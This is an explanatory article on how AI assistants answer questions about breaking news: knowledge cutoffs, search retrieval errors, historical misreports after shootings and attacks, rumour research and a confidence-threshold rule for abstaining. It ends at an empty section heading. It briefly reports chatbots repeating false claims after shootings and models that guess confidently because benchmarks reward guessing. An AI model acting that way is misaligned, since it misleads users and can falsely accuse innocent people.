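# How AI assistants should answer questions about breaking news while early reports are unreliable

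## How an AI assistant learns of an event that has just happened

Breaking news is an event, such as a shooting, an earthquake or a military strike, that journalists are still reporting for the first time and whose main facts are not yet settled. Coverage in the first hours consists of early reports, which outlets publish before officials or several independent sources have confirmed them. This coverage is incomplete at first and changes as new facts surface. People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the event while the coverage is still changing.

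An assistant can respond to a question about breaking news in roughly four ways: decline to answer until someone has confirmed the facts, answer and state how uncertain the answer is, report who says what, or search the web and give the best current answer outright. Which way makes sense depends largely on what information the assistant has when the question arrives, and that depends on how the system is engineered.

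### How many people ask

Most people do not get news from assistants, but the share who do is growing fast. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, reports that 10% of respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% called AI their main source. The full survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a separate survey of six countries, in which the share was 9%, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

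American figures are consistent with this. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes in 2025. In 2026, 15% did (3% often and 12% sometimes) and 65% never did, according to RIA Novosti's *Опрос* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of newer Pew data. By comparison, 31% of US adults often get news from television, according to Atske's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026).

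"News" here covers much more than breaking news. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news asked follow-up questions, the most common use, and 35% got the latest news. Since 10% of people use chatbots for news at all, roughly three or four in a hundred use them for the latest news. This estimate is crude because the two questions did not cover exactly the same markets. Pew asked about breaking news directly in 2025, and Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that 1% of US adults turned first to a chatbot, which is below the poll's margin of error. Another 36% went first to a preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media.

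Many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links, so a person who has never opened a chatbot may still read an AI summary of an attack. In the survey Simon describes, 57% of respondents had seen or used such answers in the past week. It is unclear how often people see them in the first hours after an event. Google turns its summaries off for some searches about breaking news.

### The knowledge cutoff

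Every AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that learns facts by training on a very large body of text. The developer stops collecting that text at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the training data contains nothing later. Testing and releasing the model takes months more, and people use it for months after that.

The size of the gap is public for at least one company. Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the standing instructions that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, places at the start of every conversation in its apps. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, gives a cutoff of the end of May 2025, eight months earlier. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, gives a cutoff of the end of January 2026, about two and a half months earlier. The shorter gap is an improvement, but the newer model's training data still can't include a shooting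 that happened this afternoon.

Old training data can also lead a model to make confident false statements about settled facts. Anthropic included the line "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States" in the Opus 4.6 system prompt to prevent one such error. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains that Claude would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because its training data contained a great deal about his false claim to have won the 2020 election.

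This is odd because Trump's inauguration took place in January 2025, four months before that model's cutoff, and should have been in the training data. A plausible explanation is that people go on writing about an event for years, so the last few months before any cutoff are thinly covered, while the 2020 dispute had four years of text. If so, a model's knowledge of events weakens gradually, starting well before the official cutoff. Willison connects the removal of the line from Opus 4.7's prompt with the newer cutoff. Anthropic had already left it out of the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February. That model's cutoff was August 2025.

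Patching by hand works for a fact that stays true for four years and that someone at the company thinks of in advance, but not for a death toll that changes by the hour. To answer questions about the toll, an assistant needs retrieval, which means fetching web pages or posts when the user asks and answering from them.

### From question to answer

Ninety minutes after an attack, a user might ask an AI assistant, "Who did the station shooting, and how many are dead?" The assistant goes through about five steps to produce a reply, and each can go wrong. Companies keep most details of how these steps work private, so the best public evidence comes from outside tests of finished products.

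*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on current news over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model turned that day's stories from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into multiple-choice questions about specific details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search on. Overall, 88% of the answers were correct, and the best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. The researchers sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the error rates are probably more out of date than the findings about where errors arise.

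A model has no clock, so the application first supplies the current date. Anthropic, for example, inserts the date and time into Claude's prompt. Without the date, the model has no way to determine how old its training data is and might mistake "the station shooting" for an earlier attack. Anthropic's published prompt applies only to its own apps, so companies that build on Claude through the programming interface have to supply the date themselves. Suzgun and colleagues included the date in every question, which ordinary users seldom do.

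The next step is search routing, the automatic decision whether a question triggers a web search, and little about it is public. Willison got Claude to list its tools, including one for searching the web and one for fetching a page, but notes that Anthropic does not publish the tool descriptions that the model receives. The published part of the prompt does contain a general rule that Claude should use a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it. When users switch search off, Anthropic instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff, to say that it often cannot know, and to point the user to web search.

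An assistant that fails to search when it needs to is much less accurate. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off and repeated the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. The models still got 51–61% right without search, but they had five options to choose from, which a person asking about a shooting wouldn't provide, and many of the stories were new developments in older ones.

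According to the Reuters Institute, Google disables AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries, for certain queries about breaking or developing stories and shows a row of news articles instead. During the Iran war, British users who searched for the latest news got the articles, while those who searched for background could still get a summary.

If the system does search, it has to turn the user's words into a query, which can carry over the user's assumptions. "The station shooting" names no city, and asking "who did" it assumes that somebody has identified the attacker. Suzgun and colleagues tested a harsher version of this problem by altering one detail in each of 100 questions about real events so that the question assumed something untrue. For example, the BBC had described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked for the make-up of the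 group of six survivors. One of the answer options repeated the BBC's description of the dead word for word. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. The researchers think the models accepted the user's version of events and then looked for material to fit it. They also caution that the set was small, English-only and deliberately adversarial, so the scores do not estimate how often ordinary questions mislead chatbots.

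The search system then ranks the pages it finds and passes a few of them to the model. Failure to find the right material caused more errors than anything else in the study. In 38.8% of wrong answers the system had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives an example from Hindi, the language with the worst results. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A chatbot retrieved an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%.

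Legal arrangements, as well as engineering, affect this step. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Two people who ask different assistants about the same attack may therefore get answers based on different reporting. When a story is 90 minutes old, few pages about it exist, and a page that the search engine copied half an hour ago may already be out of date.

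Last, the model writes the answer from the pages it has received. Mistakes at this step were rarer, but some are the kind that matter after an attack. In 8.2% of wrong answers, the model's prior expectations overrode the information on the page. In 4.5% it attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and in 1.5% it dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as the difference between "proposed" and "enacted". Links at the end of an answer are weak evidence that it is right, because Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation across the six chatbots between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. Multiple-choice questions also overstate the accuracy of all these systems. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

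This evidence has a more basic limit. The answer key was the BBC's article of that day, so a chatbot scored a point for finding what journalists had reported, whether or not the report later held up. The question-writer aimed at concrete details that a reader could check. When news is breaking, readers often can't yet check such details. All five steps can then work perfectly, and the assistant can still accurately repeat and link to a claim that turns out to be false.

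When it writes an answer, the assistant also chooses how to handle doubt, and it has three main options. Abstention means declining to answer all or part of a question. Hedging means giving an answer with words or numbers that show how sure the assistant is. Source attribution means saying who made a claim, when, and on what basis. An assistant can combine these in one reply, for example by declining to name the attacker and attributing the death toll to its source.

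### An invented example: the station shooting

The following case is invented and is simpler than most real attacks. It allows the four ways of answering to be compared on the same material. Someone opens fire at a railway station, and reports appear as follows.

| Time after the shooting | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | A news agency, citing a hospital source | At least 4 people are dead |
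| 90 minutes | Another outlet, naming no source | 7 people are dead |
| 90 minutes | Five outlets, all repeating one witness | There were two gunmen |
| 90 minutes | People posting on social media | A named man did it |
| 24 hours | Police | There was one gunman, 5 people died, and the named man was not involved |

At 90 minutes a user asks: "Who did the station shooting, and how many are dead?"

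The two death tolls, "at least 4" and 7, are different kinds of claim. "At least 4" is a lower bound, so it is still true the next day, when the police count reaches 5. If an assistant shortens it to "4 people are dead", the statement becomes false once the count rises. The figure of 7 is wrong, but the only warning at the time is that it has no source.

More outlets carry the report of two gunmen than any other claim, but it comes from a single witness. This is circular reporting, in which several outlets repeat one source's account and so appear to confirm it independently. A system that treats agreement between pages as evidence would rate the report of two gunmen as more credible than either death toll. To avoid that, it would have to detect that all five articles quote the same witness, which is easy if they name the witness and much harder if each cites only "witnesses".

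The first half of the question, "who did it", is more dangerous, although its premise isn't strictly false, since somebody did carry out the shooting. At 90 minutes, no official or news outlet in the example has named anyone, so the only material that fits the question is the social media posts accusing an innocent man. A search that closely follows the user's wording will tend to return those posts.

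## What early news reports get wrong, and how long the errors last

Each false claim in the station example resembles errors in real coverage. Journalists and social media users have named the wrong attacker, reported a second attacker who didn't exist, misstated the number of dead, announced the death of someone who was alive, settled on a motive too soon and shared pictures of the wrong people. AI chatbots repeated errors like these after the shooting of Charlie Kirk and the Bondi Beach shooting, both in 2025. Such errors can last anywhere from a few minutes to years, depending mostly on what kind of fact is wrong and who can check it.

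### Who did it

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Within hours CNN, NPR and other outlets named him as Ryan Lanza, aged 24. The gunman was Ryan's younger brother Adam, who had killed himself at the school.

Most outlets attributed the name to unnamed law enforcement officials. Just before 3 p.m., Fox News told viewers that "cops" had identified Ryan Lanza, although no officer had done so on the record, according to KPBS's *Coverage Rapid, And Often Wrong, In Tragedy's Early Hours* (2012). How the officials got the wrong name is less clear. Someone who had spoken with Ryan gave the Associated Press a plausible explanation, that Adam might have been carrying his brother's identification. The blog Media Myth Alert points out that CNN's reporter credited the name only to "a source", so it may not have come from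 the police.

Officials declined to name anyone at a 3:30 p.m. news conference. WUKY's *Newtown School Shootings* (2012) reports that federal officials had confirmed Adam Lanza's name to NPR by 7:28 p.m., though there was still no formal announcement. CNN took almost four and a half hours to correct the name fully, according to *How the Media Got Newtown Wrong*, a review of the coverage by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. In the meantime, BuzzFeed, Gawker, Slate, Fox News and others had linked to a Facebook profile in Ryan Lanza's name, according to HuffPost's *Media Initially Identify Adam Lanza, Newtown Shooting Suspect, As Ryan Lanza*. The earliest denial came from that profile, whose owner wrote that he had been at work.

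Three false reports of suspects or arrests spread within four days of the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, which killed three people. The New York Post made the first at 4:28 p.m. on the day of the bombing, less than two hours after the explosions, when it claimed that a 20-year-old Saudi man was in custody as a suspect. The police commissioner denied it about an hour later, according to Boston.com's *Timeline of Boston Marathon Bombing Events* (2015).

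Two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, several large outlets reported an arrest that had not happened. According to the Associated Press' *CNN, Fox Get It Wrong On Bombing Suspect*, CNN reported the arrest at 1:45 p.m., the Boston Globe tweeted it without attribution at 1:53, and Fox News reported it at 1:55. The Globe named CNN as its source at 1:59, and at 2:02 the AP itself said that a suspect was in custody. Shalby (2013), in *Conflicting Reports on Alleged Boston Suspect Flood Social Media*, puts the Globe's tweet before CNN's report, so it's hard to be sure who followed whom. Shalby also found that the outlets were citing each other or unnamed officials. CNN said it had three sources; according to HuffPost, the AP had one.

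Boston police denied the arrest at 2:33, 48 minutes after CNN's report. At 2:42, CNN reported that there had been no arrest, according to iMediaEthics' *More Mess-ups in Boston Marathon Explosions Reporting*, and the AP wire carried the FBI's denial at 2:59. The false report lasted longer in print. The Wenatchee World, a newspaper in Washington state, had been printing for almost half an hour when the AP's correction arrived, and thousands of readers got the wrong headline, according to Poynter (2013).

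The third Boston error was the naming of Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, as a suspect. He had been missing for a month when the FBI published photographs of two suspects at 5:10 p.m. on 18 April. At 7:39 p.m. a former classmate tweeted that he looked like one of them, and Reddit users took up the idea. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) traced how it spread. For hours the theory drew one to three tweets a minute, most of them openly speculative. Then at 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user announced that Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Within about 20 minutes, the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690.

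Listeners supposedly heard the names on police radio. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an officer had spelled out a surname, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a matter unrelated to the bombing, and someone turned "Mike" into a first name. Nobody on the radio mentioned Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing. One minute before the false tweet, its author had praised people online for trying to "be right, not first", according to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. Tripathi's sister told NPR that she received more than 58 calls from the media between 3 and 4:11 a.m. (KNAU, 2013). The FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, just before 6:40 a.m., about four hours after the tweet.

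The pattern seen on Twitter in 2013 recurred in December 2025, when social media users accused a student who had nothing to do with a shooting at Brown. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, told reporters on 16 December that if "that name" meant anything to the investigation, police would be out looking for the person, according to PolitiFact. Police later identified the perpetrator, a Portuguese man with no connection to the student, and some accusers quietly deleted their posts, according to DiResta's *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*. Neronha never said the student's name, which spared the student some publicity but also meant that anyone searching for the name could find many accusations and no official statement that plainly rejected them.

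### Whether a victim has died

On 8 January 2011 a gunman in Tucson, Arizona, shot Gabrielle Giffords, a member of the US Congress. At 2:01 p.m. Eastern time NPR reported that she was dead, but she was in surgery and survived.

Meyer (2011) explained in NPR's apology, *Editor's note on NPR's Giffords coverage*, that the network had met the usual standard of two sources, both of them in government. Neither source had first-hand knowledge. MPR News' *How NPR pronounced Gabrielle Giffords dead* (2011) reports the findings of NPR's ombudsman, Alicia Shepard. A congressional source had heard that Giffords had died in a meeting on Capitol Hill, two thousand miles from the hospital. The other report came through the news director of a Phoenix radio station, who had relied on law enforcement sources, one of the station's reporters and "very early reports on NPR.org". NPR was therefore confirming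 its story partly with its own website. Shepard later told Poynter (2011) that a sheriff's deputy in the chain was repeating a rumour and would have said so if anyone had asked how he knew.

Shortly after the broadcast, a friend of Giffords who was sitting outside the operating room with her mother phoned an NPR correspondent in Tucson and begged the network to stop reporting her death. NPR at first stuck to its report because it had two sources, according to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011). By Meyer's account, NPR issued corrections within minutes. CNN reported the death at 2:20, nineteen minutes after NPR, and said it corrected the error within 15 minutes, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *NPR Explains Erroneous Report of Giffords' Death*. Fox News, the New York Times and the Arizona Daily Star also carried the false report for a time, according to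 This Is Tucson.

This kind of mistake is older than the internet. In 1981 all three American broadcast networks reported that James Brady, the White House press secretary, had died in the attempt on President Reagan's life, but he survived.

### How many died

The official count of the dead at the World Trade Center fell for more than two years after 11 September 2001.

| Date | Official count for the World Trade Center |
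|---|---|
| 24 September 2001 | 6,789 dead and missing |
| 21 November 2001 | 3,899 |
| 23 November 2001 | 3,646 |
| December 2002 | 2,792 |
| October 2003 | 2,752 |

The early death toll for the World Trade Center was a count of missing-person reports. Worried callers from around the world had given misspelled names and partial phone numbers, so one victim could appear on the list three times. Associated Press' *WTC death toll falls below 3,900* (2001) adds that some of the missing turned out to be alive and that foreign consulates had overestimated their missing citizens by hundreds. Police also made about 40 arrests over invented victims, according to CBS News' *New WTC Death Toll Is 2,752* (2003). The peak count is uncertain too, since CBS News puts it at 6,700 and a later Associated Press story puts it at 6,886.

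The sharp drop in late November came after the city switched to relying strictly on death certificates and a list of missing persons, as Associated Press' *New York City changes method for reporting trade center toll* (2001) describes. The medical examiner's office later cut the toll to 2,749 and said it believed the number was final, but New York City Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *WTC Operational Statistics* (2015) gives 2,753.

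News organizations also had more accurate counts than the police. In the autumn of 2001, when the police count stood at 4,764, the New York Times had counted 2,943 dead or missing, USA Today 2,680 and the AP 2,625, according to O'Clery in *NY toll may be less than 3,000*. All three were within 200 of today's total. An assistant that always preferred official numbers would have been off by about 2,000. Lipton (2001) reported in *A New Count of the Dead, But Little Sense of Relief* that American diplomats and military leaders for weeks went on citing 5,000 or 6,000 dead when lower figures were already public.

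Death tolls usually settle much faster than they did at the World Trade Center, where nobody had a list of who had been inside. Early reports from Sandy Hook ranged from the high teens to nearly 30, but officials established the final count that same afternoon because they had only one building to search for victims.

How an early death toll changes depends more on what it counts than on who publishes it. A tally of confirmed deaths normally rises, while one that includes the missing tends to fall as people are found alive. An unsourced number can move either way. On the day of the Boston Marathon bombing, the New York Post cited one law enforcement source for its report of "more than 12" dead, when the bombs had killed three.

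### Attackers, motives and pictures

Even the police on the scene can find it hard to tell how many attackers there are. When a man with a rifle roamed the Westgate shopping centre in Glendale, Arizona, emergency callers gave conflicting accounts, which officers had to use to work out where he was. ABC15's *Active shooter situation led to misinformation on scene, online* reports that people kept posting about a second shooter after police had arrested the only one. A plausible reason is that witnesses in different places see the same moving man, or hear the same shots, and each reports a gunman. A report of two attackers may also be true, as it was in Boston.

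Errors about motive take the longest to correct. Within days of the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, news outlets had explained them as the revenge of bullied outcasts from a "trench coat mafia". Dave Cullen, a writer who spent a decade on the case, told NPR that none of this was true. Early reports on Sandy Hook wrongly said that the gunman's mother taught at the school and had died in her classroom, which led more than one television analyst to suggest that he had attacked children he saw as rivals for her affection. He had shot her at home, and by the next morning investigators had found no link between her and the school.

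An accurate report can lead people to share mislabelled pictures. At about 6:30 p.m. on the day of the Boston bombing, NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. Starbird and colleagues found that within an hour one Twitter user had wrongly described the child as a girl running the marathon, and another had attached a photograph of a girl in a race. People also reuse pictures from one event to the next. Starbird's *A Spotlight on Rumors* describes a photograph, supposedly of a shark swimming along a flooded road, that people shared during every major hurricane from Sandy in 2012 to Harvey in 2017.

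### What researchers have measured

Famous mistakes are a poor guide to how long an ordinary early claim stays unresolved. The best measurement comes from *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016), which uses "rumour" to mean a circulating claim that is still unverified and may turn out to be true. The researchers collected tweets about nine events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team identified the rumours, judged afterwards whether each was true, and marked the tweet that settled it where they could find one.

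The study sampled 330 conversation threads. The rumour proved true in 159, proved false in 68 and remained unverified in 103. True rumours took a median of about 2 hours to settle, and false ones took more than 14. Zubiaga and colleagues think false rumours take longer because it is harder to show that something did not happen than to confirm that it did.

The gap is large, but the exact hours are less reliable. The journalists found a settling tweet for only about 130 threads, which belonged to 41 stories. Threads about the same story tend to settle together, so the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 130. The researchers also chose heavily retweeted claims, and four of the nine subjects were single rumours, such as a secret Prince concert, rather than breaking news.

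The longer a claim stays unconfirmed, the more likely it is to be false. Of the 227 rumours that turned out true or false, 30% were false. After two hours, half of the true ones have been confirmed. If nearly all the false ones are still unresolved, they make up about 46% of what remains. After five hours, the vast majority of true rumours have been confirmed, and most of the rest are probably false. This estimate leaves out the 103 unverified threads and assumes that the rumours with known times are typical, so it supports the general trend but not the exact percentages. At 90 minutes, when the user asks about the station shooting, a lack of confirmation is still only weak evidence that a claim is false.

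An assistant would also have learned little about whether a claim was true from its popularity, its links or the confidence of the outlet reporting it. Before a rumour was confirmed or debunked, people tended to support it whether it was true or false, with only slightly more support for the true ones. At that stage, tweets about false rumours offered evidence, such as a link or a quotation, at least as often as tweets about true ones. Accounts with a high ratio of followers to accounts followed, most of them news organisations, were more likely than others to support a rumour and to sound certain about it, regardless of how it turned out.

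Far fewer people pass on corrections than the original errors. Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets on the Boston bombing and coded by hand every distinct tweet about three false rumours.

| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or private contractors staged the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
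| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections of the Tripathi rumour overtook the false tweets soon after the FBI named the real suspects, and the rumour ended within a few hours. False tweets about the girl, however, kept circulating at a low level after the corrections had stopped, and the rumour of a staged attack revived even after police had caught the surviving bomber. Earlier work on a 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one correction for every false tweet, so the Boston ratios do not hold for every event.

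An official denial can work quickly. The University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016) summarises Cynthia Andrews and colleagues' study of two rumours. One began during the Sydney siege, when a radio host said that police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. The officers were touring a mosque by arrangement. Of 1,279 tweets about the raids, 38% affirmed the story and 57% denied it. Nearly all the affirmations came in the first 80 minutes, before the Australian Federal Police denied the story in a single tweet. After that, people shared the denial about once a second, and the rumour never returned in strength.

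The second rumour began in January 2015, when flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet flight to Mexico. An employee noticed the story about 20 minutes after it surfaced, and the airline denied it about 10 minutes later. WestJet was almost sure by then, but could not yet speak to the crew. It confirmed the denial five minutes later. Even a firm official statement may therefore be a well-informed guess. Andrews and colleagues studied two denials that both succeeded, so we can't tell from their work how often denials fail.

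News websites often make the problem worse. Silverman (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, analysed more than 1,500 articles about over 100 online rumours from August to December 2014. Many sites did little or no checking and linked to other media reports, which often cited still others. These chains frequently led back to a social media post or a thinly sourced claim. Sites sometimes declared a claim true in the headline but called it unverified in the article, and they were inconsistent about following up after publication. If a page has no correction, the claim may have held up, or the publisher may have lost interest. Silverman's sample included celebrity stories and hoaxes, so it probably overstates how carelessly large newsrooms cover a mass shooting. This limitation matters less for a retrieval system, which may fetch pages from careless sites as well as large newsrooms.

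### The rules newsrooms use

Journalists have long had these problems and have rules for dealing with them. The best known set for the public is On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, a one-page guide that the New York radio station WNYC first published in September 2013, after CBS and NBC misidentified the gunman in a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, according to KQED's *On the Media breaking news handbook* (2013). Its first rule, as quoted by the Center for News Literacy, is that "in the immediate aftermath, news outlets will get it wrong." Other rules tell readers to compare several sources and to distrust anonymous ones, because reporters use the phrase "law enforcement official" for both federal agents and ordinary patrol officers, according to KCUR's *On the Media presents a consumer's guide to breaking news* (2013).

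Comparing sources works only if the sources are independent. CNN had three sources for its false report of an arrest, and NPR had two for its false report that Giffords had died. Scott Simon, an NPR presenter, said of the Giffords report that two sources are not reliable if they are in no position to know. Shepard's question, "How do you know that?", is the better test because it exposes a copied claim however many people repeat it. An assistant can't phone the deputy to ask, but it can check whether an article explains how its source knows. Very often the article doesn't explain this.

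Waiting for officials to speak on the record would have prevented the Lanza, Boston arrest and Tripathi errors. When the FBI denied the Boston arrest, it urged journalists to verify reports "through appropriate official channels", according to Business Insider's *FBI Shreds The Media Over Unverified Boston Marathon Reports*. But officials may stay silent for hours, and waiting for them doesn't prevent errors when they are wrong. At Sandy Hook, authorities first said that the gunman had used two pistols and left his rifle in a car. By the next afternoon, the latest information was that he had shot all the victims with the rifle.

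Where a warning appears also matters. NPR's news blog had posted the false report about Giffords, and Shepard praised its author for stressing that nothing was certain. MPR News disagreed because the caution was in the live blog's first entry, which newer entries had pushed to the bottom of the page. The entry that reported her death had no caveat. MPR News concluded that every time-stamped entry on a live blog needs its own. This matters even more for retrieval, which may give a model one paragraph of a page without the warning.

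Silverman recommends that newsrooms take a middle way between "mindless propagation and wordless restraint" by checking a claim before repeating it and debunking it if it is false. He argues that this often takes minutes rather than hours.

### Which facts settle first

A fact tends to settle early when one institution can look it up and has a reason to announce the answer. Police know whether they have arrested someone, and a hospital knows whether a patient is alive, so false reports on these points lasted minutes or about an hour. The attacker's name took longer to settle, roughly four hours in both the Lanza and Tripathi cases and several days at Brown, where police first had to find him. A death toll settles within a day if all the victims are in one known place, but can take years otherwise. Details about weapons and the attacker's links to a place may take another day. Nobody can look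 up a motive, so a confident account of one in the first hours is usually a guess.

This ordering rests mostly on anecdotes. Zubiaga and colleagues timed true and false rumours but did not separate names from death tolls or motives. The evidence on the number of attackers is limited to scattered stories like the one from Glendale. The best-documented cases are American, and people remember them because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often a first report is right. Zubiaga's sample partly corrects for this. Among the rumours that were resolved as true or false, true ones outnumbered false ones by more than two to one.

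## The case for declining to answer until facts are confirmed

The case for declining rests on the harm of a false accusation. In the station example, an assistant that repeats the name from social media accuses an innocent man of murder, and the police don't clear him until the next day. Twitter users also falsely accused Sunil Tripathi after the Boston bombing. The person asking gains very little. Someone who learns an attacker's name after 90 minutes rather than 24 hours can do almost nothing with it except look the man up or pass the name on. The risk falls on the man named, who has no say in the conversation.

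Corrections are a weak remedy. After the Boston bombing, false tweets far outnumbered the tweets correcting them. A chatbot's mistake is probably harder to correct than one in a tweet or an article. A newspaper can change its page and strangers can reply to a tweet, but a chatbot answers in a private conversation, where nobody else sees the error. The user may have closed that conversation, and learns of the error only by asking again or reading the news elsewhere.

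The wait is often short. An assistant that held back for an hour would have avoided repeating CNN's false report of an arrest in Boston, and the true rumours in Zubiaga's sample were typically confirmed in about two hours. Ninety minutes after a shooting, it is also often impossible to find out who did it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real-world questions have no available answer, however good the model and its search, and that a model can avoid inventing one by abstaining.

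### How sure is sure enough

An assistant that declined everything uncertain would have little to say about any news, so this view needs a rule for when to speak. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose one in the form of a scoring scheme for tests. The tester picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

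p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise.

Take t = 0.75, which makes the penalty 3 points, and a confidence of 0.6. Answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, the same answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model should give it. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

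A confidence of 0.6 is realistic for early news, since Zubiaga's sample suggests that a typical claim still unconfirmed at 90 minutes has roughly a 60% chance of being true. An assistant that knew nothing else about the claim would repeat it under a penalty of 1 and withhold it under a penalty of 3.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, which amounts to t = 0. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers end up with models that guess because they tune them to do well on such tests. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score when the search is inconclusive.

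### A suspect's name and an evacuation notice

The rule does not set the threshold t. Let L be the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both compared with saying nothing. Then t = L/(1 + L). The ratios below are invented, but they show how much reasonable thresholds can differ for claims about the same attack.

| Claim | Harm if wrong, relative to benefit if right | Threshold |
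|---|---|---|
| A named man is the attacker | 99 | 0.99 |
| Five people have died | 1 | 0.5 |
| Police have told people to leave the area | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| The danger is over and people can go back | 99 | 0.99 |

Naming the wrong person can ruin their life, while naming the right one mostly satisfies curiosity a few hours early. A false evacuation notice usually leads to nothing worse than a wasted walk, and a true one may save a life, so an assistant should pass it on at a level of confidence at which naming anyone would be reckless. Safety information can't all have the same threshold either, because a mistaken all-clear can send people towards a gunman. Even an evacuation notice needs more certainty if it specifies a route.

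Someone has to choose these numbers, because the scoring scheme doesn't supply them. Kalai and colleagues (2025) thought the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but called this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty in the question, as some exams do, but concede that real users rarely state one. People who ask about a shooting don't specify a 99-point penalty for a wrong name, so the developer has to decide in advance how much certainty each kind of claim needs.

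### Withholding one claim

Many refusals reject a whole question because one part of it is risky. The threshold rule applies to claims, and a question about breaking news usually involves several. An assistant can withhold the name and still answer the rest. For the station shooting, a careful version of this view would produce something like this:

> "There has been a shooting at the station, and people have died. Police haven't given a death toll yet or identified an attacker, so I won't name anyone. If you are near the station, it's best to follow the instructions on the police's own channels. More should be clear in a few hours, and I can check again then."

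Nothing in this answer proves false when the police report the next day, and it doesn't mention the accused man. An answer that referred to "unconfirmed posts naming" him would give his name to readers who had never heard it, even though every word was true.

The answer omits a useful figure, the hospital staff's count of "at least 4" deaths. Hospital staff are in a position to know about deaths, so the count would probably pass a threshold of 0.5 and perhaps one of 0.75. Someone who applies the rule to each claim separately would therefore include it, though someone who insists on official confirmation would not.

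The case is harder when the user names a man and asks whether he did it. The assistant can reply that police have not identified anyone, but this does not clear him. The student wrongly accused after the Brown shooting was in this position.

Researchers who test abstention also count partial answers as abstention. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks, an agent abstains if it does the safe part of a task and blocks or flags the rest.

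### What chatbots did after the Butler shooting

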